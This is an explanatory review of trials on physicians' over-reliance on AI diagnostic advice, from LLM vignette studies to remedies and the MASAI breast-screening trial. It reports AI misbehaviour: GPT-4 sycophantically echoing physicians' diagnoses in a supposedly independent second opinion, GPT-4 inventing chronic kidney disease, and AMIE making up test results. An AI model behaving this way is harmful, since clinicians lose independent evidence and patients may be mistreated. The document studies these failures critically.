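| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer (second-opinion group) | 75% |
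| The same physicians afterwards | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87–90% (the paper gives several figures) |

The second-opinion group beat the 75% baseline by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6), and the first-opinion group beat it by 9.9 points (4.7 to 15). The order made no clear difference to the total score, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points.

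Order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which make up four of the 19 points. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on this part than those who saw it second (interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI is more persuasive before physicians have finished their own assessment. This would be a form of anchoring, which helped here because the AI was usually right. In Milan, seeing the deliberately altered mammogram recommendations first or second made little difference to how many radiologists followed them.

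In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8% of the total. The system performed well on the vignettes, but some physicians evidently abandoned a better answer after consulting it.

No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% baseline comes from physicians who knew they would get a second try. They may have put less effort into the first one, and some might have improved just by looking at the case again. The 75% is close to the 74% in the 2023 trial, so reduced effort probably doesn't explain much of the improvement. To rule out the second look as an explanation, the trial would need another group that revised its answers using only ordinary resources.

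Everett and colleagues credit the system's design for the better results, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But 39% of their physicians used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in 2023. Physicians also had to paste the whole case into the system, so the model had all the information. That requirement may have helped as much as the comparison table, which the system failed to display in 10% of second-opinion cases.

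### An AI second opinion that follows the first

The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. In the second-opinion group, however, those answers were in the same message as the case, and Everett and colleagues noticed signs in the transcripts that the model was using the answers anyway.

To check, the researchers took 29 cases from each group, all based on the same two vignettes. They counted how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three diagnoses that a physician in the second-opinion group had first proposed. This happened in 1 of 29 cases (3%) when the model did not have the physician's answers, and in 14 of 29 (48%) when it did. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they used another LLM, GPT-4o, to judge which diagnoses matched,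 but a rise from 1 to 14 would be hard to explain by chance.

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with its user. Everett and colleagues link it to training on human ratings, because people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

A sycophantic second opinion can be worse than none. Suppose a physician suspects pneumonia and the AI also ranks it first. If the AI based its ranking on the case alone, its agreement is evidence, and she should be somewhat more confident. If it ranked pneumonia first only because she suspected it, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change her confidence. She sees the same list in both cases, so she can't tell from it which one applies. A radiologist's and an image classifier's readings overlap because they use the same image, but here the AI's ranking also depends on the physician's conclusion. Developers could avoid this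 by having the AI generate its list before it receives hers.

### Difficult cases and longer lists

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025; first version released in 2023) tested AMIE, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model trained further on medical text. They used 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Twenty US internal medicine physicians took part, with two of similar experience assigned to each case. Both wrote a differential diagnosis unaided, then one revised it using search engines and other references, and the other using those resources plus AMIE.

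| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Physicians listed the correct diagnosis about 7 percentage points more often with AMIE than with search, but ranked it first only 1 point more often. AMIE seems to have helped mainly by suggesting diseases that physicians had not thought of, and physicians still had difficulty recognising which suggestion was right. Their lists were also longer with AMIE, averaging 7.6 entries against 6.9 with search. The extra length probably doesn't explain the whole 7-point gain, because specialists also rated the AMIE lists as more appropriate.

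Physicians added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases after using AMIE and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. This is a better result than the radiology experiments might suggest, but a wrong suggestion could do less harm in this task. A physician can add one to a list of eight and still keep her own correct diagnosis, whereas a radiologist has to either recall the woman or send her home.

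Physicians using AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone. In interviews, they described discarding suggestions that seemed irrelevant, and McDuff and colleagues note that the physicians tended to anchor on their own first list. The study design may have strengthened this tendency by making everyone write a list before getting any help. Several physicians also said their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards wrong conclusions, which resembles the sycophancy in Everett and colleagues' trial.

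### A certified system in rheumatology

GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and AMIE was a research system. Prof. Valmed is an LLM product that received the EU's CE mark in March 2025, so its maker can sell it for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Johannes Knitza of Philipps University Marburg and colleagues have released as a preprint. They recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The trial ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to its registry entry, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot in Rheumatology*. "Retrieval augmented" means the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

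Each physician diagnosed three cases of uncommon diseases from published reports. Physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 49.2% of cases with the system and 39.2% without it, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). Physicians were clearly faster with the system, taking an average of 94 seconds compared with 206 without it.

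Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, and its three candidates included the correct diagnosis in 47.6% of its answers. Both figures nearly match those of the physicians who used it. The physicians may have largely adopted its answers, which would also explain the speed. Matching averages can't prove this, but an exploratory analysis by Knitza and colleagues also suggested substantial over-reliance.

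After physicians in the AI group used Prof. Valmed, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% and their accuracy from 22% to 33%, so the gap between the two grew from 17 to 24 points. Physicians in the other group were also overconfident. A physician who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may cancel the test that would have corrected it, but vignettes that end with the diagnosis don't measure this.

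The study used only three cases, so its accuracy figures depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose. One was Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the eyes and inner ears, described in a vignette only a few lines long. Prof. Valmed may do better on common rheumatic diseases, though physicians also need less help with those.

### Planted errors in LLM advice

In all these trials, any mistakes were the LLM's own. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors. Between June and August 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

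The researchers offered every physician advice from GPT-4o. The advice was unaltered for 22 physicians, but for the other 22 it contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could use ordinary references instead, but about 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
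|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures, from the preprint, average over all six cases, so they understate the effect of each planted error. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as the others on their three unaltered cases, they averaged about 62% on the three altered ones, 23 points lower than with good advice. The adjusted difference would make the loss 28 points. On the same assumption, they still put the right diagnosis first in about six of every ten altered cases, so many of them noticed the error, didn't look at the advice or trusted their own view more.

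No participants worked without GPT-4o, so the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation.

The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. Fluently written AI mistakes could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of instruction, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Other researchers have tested nudges and explanations as ways to prevent this.

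### Why treatment plans are harder to score

A vignette about diagnosis usually has one correct answer, such as the disease that a biopsy later confirmed. Treatment decisions are less clear-cut, because patients with the same disease may need different plans and good physicians may disagree about the same patient. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* lists factors in these decisions such as the choice of tests, the patient's preferences, the limits of the local health system and the option of watching and waiting.

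In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), expert panels decided which answers deserved points. For each case, a member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists revised a scoring guide over several rounds. A score of 40% means that the answer contained 40% of what the panel would give credit for, not that the physician passed or failed. No physician would be expected to write down everything on the guide.

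The supplement to the published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, includes a case with its scoring guide. A 72-year-old woman who has just had her gallbladder removed has a few brief episodes of atrial fibrillation, then one that lasts two hours. The physician has to decide whether to start a blood thinner, which would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of bleeding.

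The guide gives two points for starting the drug and none for holding off. It gives another seven for naming factors that should influence the decision, such as the patient's wishes and her score on a standard scale of stroke risk. Across the whole case, about 12 of the 23 points are for naming relevant factors or uses of a test result, and the rest are for choosing tests, drugs and monitoring. One physician recommended the drug, discussed the woman's ability to pay for it and her risk of falls, and got 21 points. Another preferred to hold off because of the recent surgery, arranged heart monitoring and an early cardiology appointment, and got 8. The second answer was much less detailed, but its main decision was at least arguable, since the researchers chose the case because it had no clear right answer.

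Another weakness of the method is that graders did not deduct points for wrong statements, as GPT-4's own answer to this case shows. GPT-4 did not answer whether the woman should have the drug. When asked which blood thinner would be best, it justified its choice partly by her "CKD stage II", a mild form of chronic kidney disease, though nothing in the vignette indicates that she has kidney disease. Under the guide, naming a suitable drug still earns full marks. An invented illness could matter a great deal for a real patient, since kidney function affects the choice and dose of many drugs.

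### Results for treatment advice

Goh and colleagues ran the management trial between November 2023 and April 2024 with 92 US physicians and five cases. Half the physicians had access to GPT-4. All 92 received the information in stages and could not change earlier answers, which is closer to hospital work than reading a complete case on one page.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

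The scoring guides reward thoroughness, so physicians with GPT-4 might have gained points just by writing more. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports that their advantage shrank to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7) after adjustment for answer length. The adjusted figure could be too low, because the adjustment also removes the benefit of useful additions, such as a question about the patient's wishes that GPT-4 reminded the physician to ask. If the guides measure good care, the true benefit probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

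The researchers also rated how likely each response was to harm a patient, and how badly. The likelihood of harm was high for 4.2% of responses given with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those given without it, and medium for 8.5% and 11.4%. Ratings of severe harm were almost identical, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without. This is mildly reassuring, but dangerous answers were too rare for the trial to detect a moderate difference between the groups.

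### Do physicians follow treatment advice differently?

In two trials by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 matched the model's own score on management but fell well short of it on diagnosis. The management trial contains evidence against concluding that physicians make better use of AI for treatment than for diagnosis. On its questions about diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher than physicians without it (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 21.0). On management decisions, they scored 6.1 points higher (2.5 to 9.7). The intervals overlap, so the gain may not have been larger for diagnosis, but there is no sign that it was smaller.

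The contrast between the trials must then have another cause. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests differences in the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with the model. The scoring seems especially likely. GPT-4 alone got less than half the points on the management cases, so physicians had a smaller gap to close. It got 92% on the diagnostic cases, where a physician who ignored some of its output scored noticeably lower than the model.

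Neither trial shows how physicians respond to wrong treatment advice, because the researchers planted no errors. Physicians might resist it more than a wrong diagnosis, because they know the patient's wishes and what the local hospital can offer, or less, because errors are harder to recognise in a plan with no single right answer. Researchers could test this by planting errors in both the diagnoses and the treatment advice for the same cases, and counting how often physicians accept each error, separately from the total score.

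### What vignettes leave out

A vignette begins after someone has done much of the diagnostic work by asking the right questions, examining the patient and choosing the tests. Everett and colleagues note that their trial took these steps for granted. In a clinic, a physician who suspects a heart attack asks about chest pain and writes a note that emphasizes it. An LLM that reads the note will probably suggest a heart attack too, even if her diagnosis is hidden from it. Its agreement would then partly repeat her first impression, as in the second-opinion group.

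Vignettes are also unusually complete. McDuff and colleagues describe their cases as puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer, and point out that no such summary exists when a patient first arrives. Real records have gaps, and LLMs may make up what is missing. In a pilot study, AMIE made up answers when physicians asked about laboratory values and scans that were not in the case, so McDuff and colleagues told participants in the main study not to ask such questions. A hospital can give its staff the same warning, but physicians have good reason to ask about a missing test result.

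The time limits in these trials don't reproduce clinical time pressure well. Participants had about an hour for five or six cases, with no interruptions and no patient in the room. They could also paste in a written case. In practice, a physician would first have to write the case or assemble it from the record, which could use up much of the time that Prof. Valmed saved. In the management trial, GPT-4 added time even with the case already written. Two extra minutes per patient would add 40 minutes to a day with 20 patients, and physicians under that pressure might read the output less carefully or stop using it.

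The choice of cases could also make LLMs look more useful than they would be in an ordinary clinic. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases with few plausible diagnoses, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes hard cases. Most patients have common illnesses that a physician recognises unaided, so the software can add less, while a confident wrong suggestion can still lead to an unnecessary test. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs are trained on many texts written like vignettes, which may give them an advantage that disappears with real notes.

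GPT-4, GPT-4o and the version of AMIE in these trials are well behind current models, which probably make fewer mistakes on the same cases. Physicians may not catch a larger share of the remaining mistakes, because a more reliable system gives them less reason to check.

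## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

Better models alone may not make clinicians better at catching errors, so researchers have tried changing what the advice looks like, when it appears and what clinicians know about it. A remedy is useful only if it helps more when the advice is wrong than it hurts when the advice is right. Because a good system is right most of the time, even a small drop in clinicians' performance on those cases can cancel the gain.

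### Explanations

A clinician who can see the AI's reasons should be able to reject its answer when the reasons are bad. For an image classifier, the explanation is usually a heat map or box over the part of the scan that most influenced the score.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations from a classifier whose reasons were plainly bad. According to The Hospitalist, they surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations, and 231 saw them without.

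Predictions from the standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, according to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased predictions recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could easily be chance, even though the explanations showed that the AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations may have failed because a highlight shows which part of an image mattered but not why, so clinicians may have supplied a sensible reason themselves.

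A separate online experiment compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. Between April and September 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them residents, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half of the experimental conditions used local explanations, which were boxes around the important areas of the X-ray. The other half used global explanations, which put a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray.

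| | Local (boxes) | Global (example image) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice when it was right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The boxes helped physicians accept right advice and saved them about four seconds per case, but didn't detectably help them reject wrong advice. Physicians also agreed with advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that boxes made the advice more persuasive but no easier to check. All the advice in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

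*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, includes a study that compared AI predictions with and without an explanation. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

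LLMs can explain themselves in sentences, which might be easier to check than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 US radiologists in November and December 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 short cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, with CT or MRI images. A control group of 24 had no AI, and the others saw answers from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats.

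| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 30 | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

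(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the short answer. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when prompted to reason step by step. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, though it still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

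Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the figures for ranked lists were high because five named diseases look like a complete set, so physicians stop considering anything else. However, the size of the difference is uncertain because the groups were small, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. After adjustment for experience and other differences between the radiologists, the step-by-step format was no longer significantly better than either of the others. It also gave radiologists more to read, with an average of 189 words compared with 63 for the short answer.

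### Showing confidence or withholding output

If an AI system shows its confidence, clinicians can in principle rely on its advice when confidence is high and ignore it when confidence is low. This only works if the confidence is calibrated, and the confidence LLMs report often isn't. The chest X-ray experiment with boxes and example images also displayed a confidence level, but the researchers chose it at random between 65% and 94%. The experiment found no evidence that a higher level made physicians more confident in their own diagnosis. Because the levels were unrelated to whether the advice was right, the experiment can't show whether calibrated ones would help.

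A more drastic option is selective prediction, in which the system withholds output that is likely to do harm and leaves the decision to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 clinicians in nine US states, again with vignettes of acute respiratory failure. A model scored each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD separately, and a patient could have any combination of them. The clinicians then chose treatments.

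All 259 clinicians began with three cases without AI. In the next six, 125 of them saw every prediction. For the other 134, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced each prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. These clinicians also had to confirm that they understood this to mean the AI was giving no opinion. The results below cover only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

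| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in undertreatment. The paper's full title says that selective prediction increases false negatives, which is true relative to clinicians who had no AI, but the rate was practically the same as among clinicians who saw the bad predictions. Which error matters more depends on the disease, and Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful in acute respiratory failure.

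The clinicians seem to have become worse at recognising the patients who needed treatment. If they had only become more reluctant to treat, unnecessary treatment should have fallen below the level without AI, and it did not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the message to mean the disease was absent, despite having confirmed otherwise. Others may have focused on the diagnoses for which the AI still showed a score. Either way, the message had a somewhat similar effect to the AI not flagging a scan.

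Among clinicians who had never used decision support, undertreatment was 13 points higher when predictions were withheld than when there was no AI. Among those who had used it, the difference was 2 points. Experience with decision support may teach clinicians what a withheld prediction means, but this comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians with that experience were also older and more often physicians.

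Real software would probably do worse than the system in this experiment. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they withheld every wrong one, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A hospital's system would have to decide using its own uncertainty estimates, so it would show some wrong predictions that it rated as highly certain and withhold many correct ones.

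The system can hide a large share of its predictions. In one test on images of the digestive tract, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that a model's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it kept only the quarter of cases it was surest about. Experts would have to read the other three quarters. Even in the quarter it kept, the model found only 61% of the abnormal cases. Better methods can reduce the number of cases experts must read. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes a method that matched an earlier one's performance at detecting fluid around the lungs while referring 36% of patients to experts instead of 69%.

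Such studies measure the software, often with simulated clinicians. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a second model hides predictions that it expects to be poor. In one version of the evaluation, simulated clinicians accepted every visible prediction for older or sicker patients and 20% of the rest. Jabbour and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust such simulations, because real clinicians also reacted to the withheld predictions.

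### Order and timing

Asking clinicians to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's should limit anchoring, though it means they must look at each case twice. The evidence so far is disappointing. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists followed altered advice almost as often when they had given their own opinion first. In an online search task, people who searched before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall but more of those the computer had marked correctly.

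Looking briefly at a scan before seeing the AI's advice may not help much either if clinicians don't commit to an answer first. The 220 physicians in the chest X-ray experiment had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, yet only about a quarter of their diagnoses were correct when the advice was wrong. The system then presented the AI's text as an answer they could accept, edit or reject, which may have made accepting it too easy.

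Clinicians can also benefit less from advice shown late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions clearly improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion found something similar for final diagnoses. Showing the AI's advice last may therefore reduce both its benefits and its harms, and whether that helps overall depends on how often the AI is right.

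Another option is to show advice only when a clinician asks for it. This fits the results of the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, where predictions helped those who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that a condition was absent. But the approach relies on clinicians knowing when they need help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, using the LLM was voluntary, and physicians whose advice contained planted errors still scored 14 points lower. The trial had no group that saw the advice automatically, so voluntary use may still have reduced the loss.

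### Behavioural nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any of the options. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June 2026, describes a randomised trial of one. Seventy-two physicians worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had completed at least 10 hours of structured training on LLMs, according to a registry listing, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

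The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The second gave an accuracy rating for the recommendation in that case, with a traffic light in a matching colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the output of three LLMs from different model families. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

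Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the improvement could be large or barely noticeable. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, physicians gained about 15 points on each of those.

The two cues appeared together, so their combined effect doesn't show which one worked. The traffic light seems the more likely of the two, because it can identify individual cases in which the AI is wrong, which a general accuracy figure can't do. In the age-guessing experiment described earlier, telling people how often the AI was right also made little difference. However, the traffic light is more than a nudge, because it gives physicians the output of three other models.

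The trial used errors planted in ChatGPT's advice, which the other three models had no particular reason to share. In practice, models trained on similar text may well make some of the same mistakes, and the traffic light would then be green when the advice is wrong. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with ChatGPT's own errors to find out how often this happens.

Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which also exaggerates the benefit of any remedy that makes physicians more suspicious. Suppose the cues raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong but lowered them by 4.8 when it was right, because some good advice got a red or yellow light. The average gain would still be 7.6 points. With a system that is wrong in only one case in ten, the same cues would lower the average score by about 2.3 points. If the 7.6-point gain instead came entirely from cases with wrong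 advice, the cues would raise the average score with that system by about 1.5 points. Running three more models for every case also adds cost and possibly delay.

### Training and warnings

Neither the nudge trial nor the earlier trial with planted errors can show whether training reduces over-reliance, because every physician in both had already been trained.

Medical schools are starting to try training students not to over-rely on AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised with a chatbot. According to the article, researchers have done little to evaluate automation bias at this stage of training.

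A warning takes much less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. In one approach, the researchers changed how they described the AI's accuracy, for example by emphasising its errors. According to the paper's full title, warnings reduced how much people took on the AI's bias. The diseases, images and AI were all fictitious, so prior knowledge could not affect the results. However, an experienced physician might respond differently, and might stop noticing a warning that appears with every case.

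Warnings about AI are based on the assumption that people trust the advice because it comes from a machine. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Clinicians may need practice in checking advice from any source.

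### Giving the AI and the radiologist separate jobs

All these remedies keep the clinician and the AI working on the same question. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, proposed in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that they should mostly stop doing so. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three arrangements:

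| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepares the case, for example by collecting the patient's history from the records | Interprets the scan |
| Doctor first | Drafts the report and suggests follow-up | Makes the initial diagnosis |
| Case allocation | Handles some cases alone, such as clearly normal scans | Reads other cases alone, and some together with the AI |

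A department could switch between these arrangements. In Rajpurkar's example, a trauma centre uses the AI-first arrangement for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first arrangement when it teaches residents.

The argument for keeping radiologists and the AI apart is that radiologists can't over-rely on an opinion they never see. The delegation policy estimated from the experiment with 227 radiologists also supports separating them, since it seldom assigned a case to both. But in that experiment, statistically combining the radiologists' judgments with the AI's scores was more accurate than using the AI alone. Keeping them apart gives up this potential benefit, which may be reasonable if people can't obtain it anyway.

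Giving the AI and the radiologist separate jobs doesn't always remove over-reliance. A radiologist who reads an AI summary of a patient's records can't tell what it left out unless she opens the records herself, which would use up the time the summary saved. In the doctor-first arrangement, she reads the scan independently, but she still has to check the draft report, and the AI gives her no second opinion that might catch a cancer she missed.

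Case allocation faces the most serious objection, because if the AI clears a scan on its own, no radiologist can catch its mistake. A hospital would also need software that covers everything a radiologist would look for. Legal duties of human oversight may also limit what the AI can clear.

Rajpurkar and Topol accept that much of this is unproven. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patients' outcomes, and for a new form of clinical certification, because the FDA's usual review does not cover how a system fits into a department's work. Rajpurkar says "We're not there yet" about general systems that could handle such a range of tasks. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they also expect the boundaries between the three arrangements to blur in practice, which would bring back some of the mixing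 that the proposal is meant to avoid. The article notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI and so has a commercial interest in the field.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports the claim that they reduce harm from wrong advice.

| Rank | Remedy | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case-specific traffic light with an accuracy figure | 72 physicians, vignettes only | Higher scores overall, in one preprint |
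| 2 | Withholding wrong predictions | 259 hospital clinicians, vignettes only | Less unnecessary treatment, but no less undertreatment |
| 3 | Warnings | Participants in a fictitious diagnosis task | Less influence from a biased AI |
| 4 | Own opinion first | Six radiologists reading mammograms | Little or no protection |
| 5 | Explanations | Radiologists and other clinicians, mostly with short online cases | Better use of right advice, no clear protection from wrong advice |
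| 6 | Separate roles | No trial of the full proposal; a calculation from data on 227 radiologists | Unknown |

Training is not in the table because neither trial of trained physicians can isolate its effect. Explanations rank low because the results were poor, even though researchers have studied them more than any other approach here. Separate roles rank last because no trial has tested them, and they could move up quickly.

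The first two remedies worked in trials that used vignettes, but neither trial tested radiologists doing their own work. Using the traffic light in mammography would require more classifiers that make different mistakes from the first, and these may be hard to find when all of them are trained on similar images.

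## Trials of AI within breast screening programmes

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), radiologists used AI in their everyday work, and researchers followed the women for two years to see which cancers screening had missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading; 172 women declined. Sixteen radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read the mammograms of both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

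### How the radiologists used the AI

MASAI used Transpara (version 1.7.0), a commercial system that is now at least five years old. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that it gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The second reader could see the first reader's verdict, as is normal in that region, so double reading in MASAI was less independent than in programmes that hide the first verdict.

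The radiologists could see the score for every examination. They first read each mammogram without marks and then, if the score was 8 or higher, switched on marks around suspicious areas. The examinations with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, carried an extra label, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the AI was obviously wrong. In both groups, they could send a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

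Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the score separated low risk from high risk very well:

| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score the examinations of the other 306 women, which had standard double reading. Overall, 92% of the examinations were read by only one radiologist, but 85% of the cancers were in those read by two.

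### Cancers found and readings saved

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers that radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

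| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

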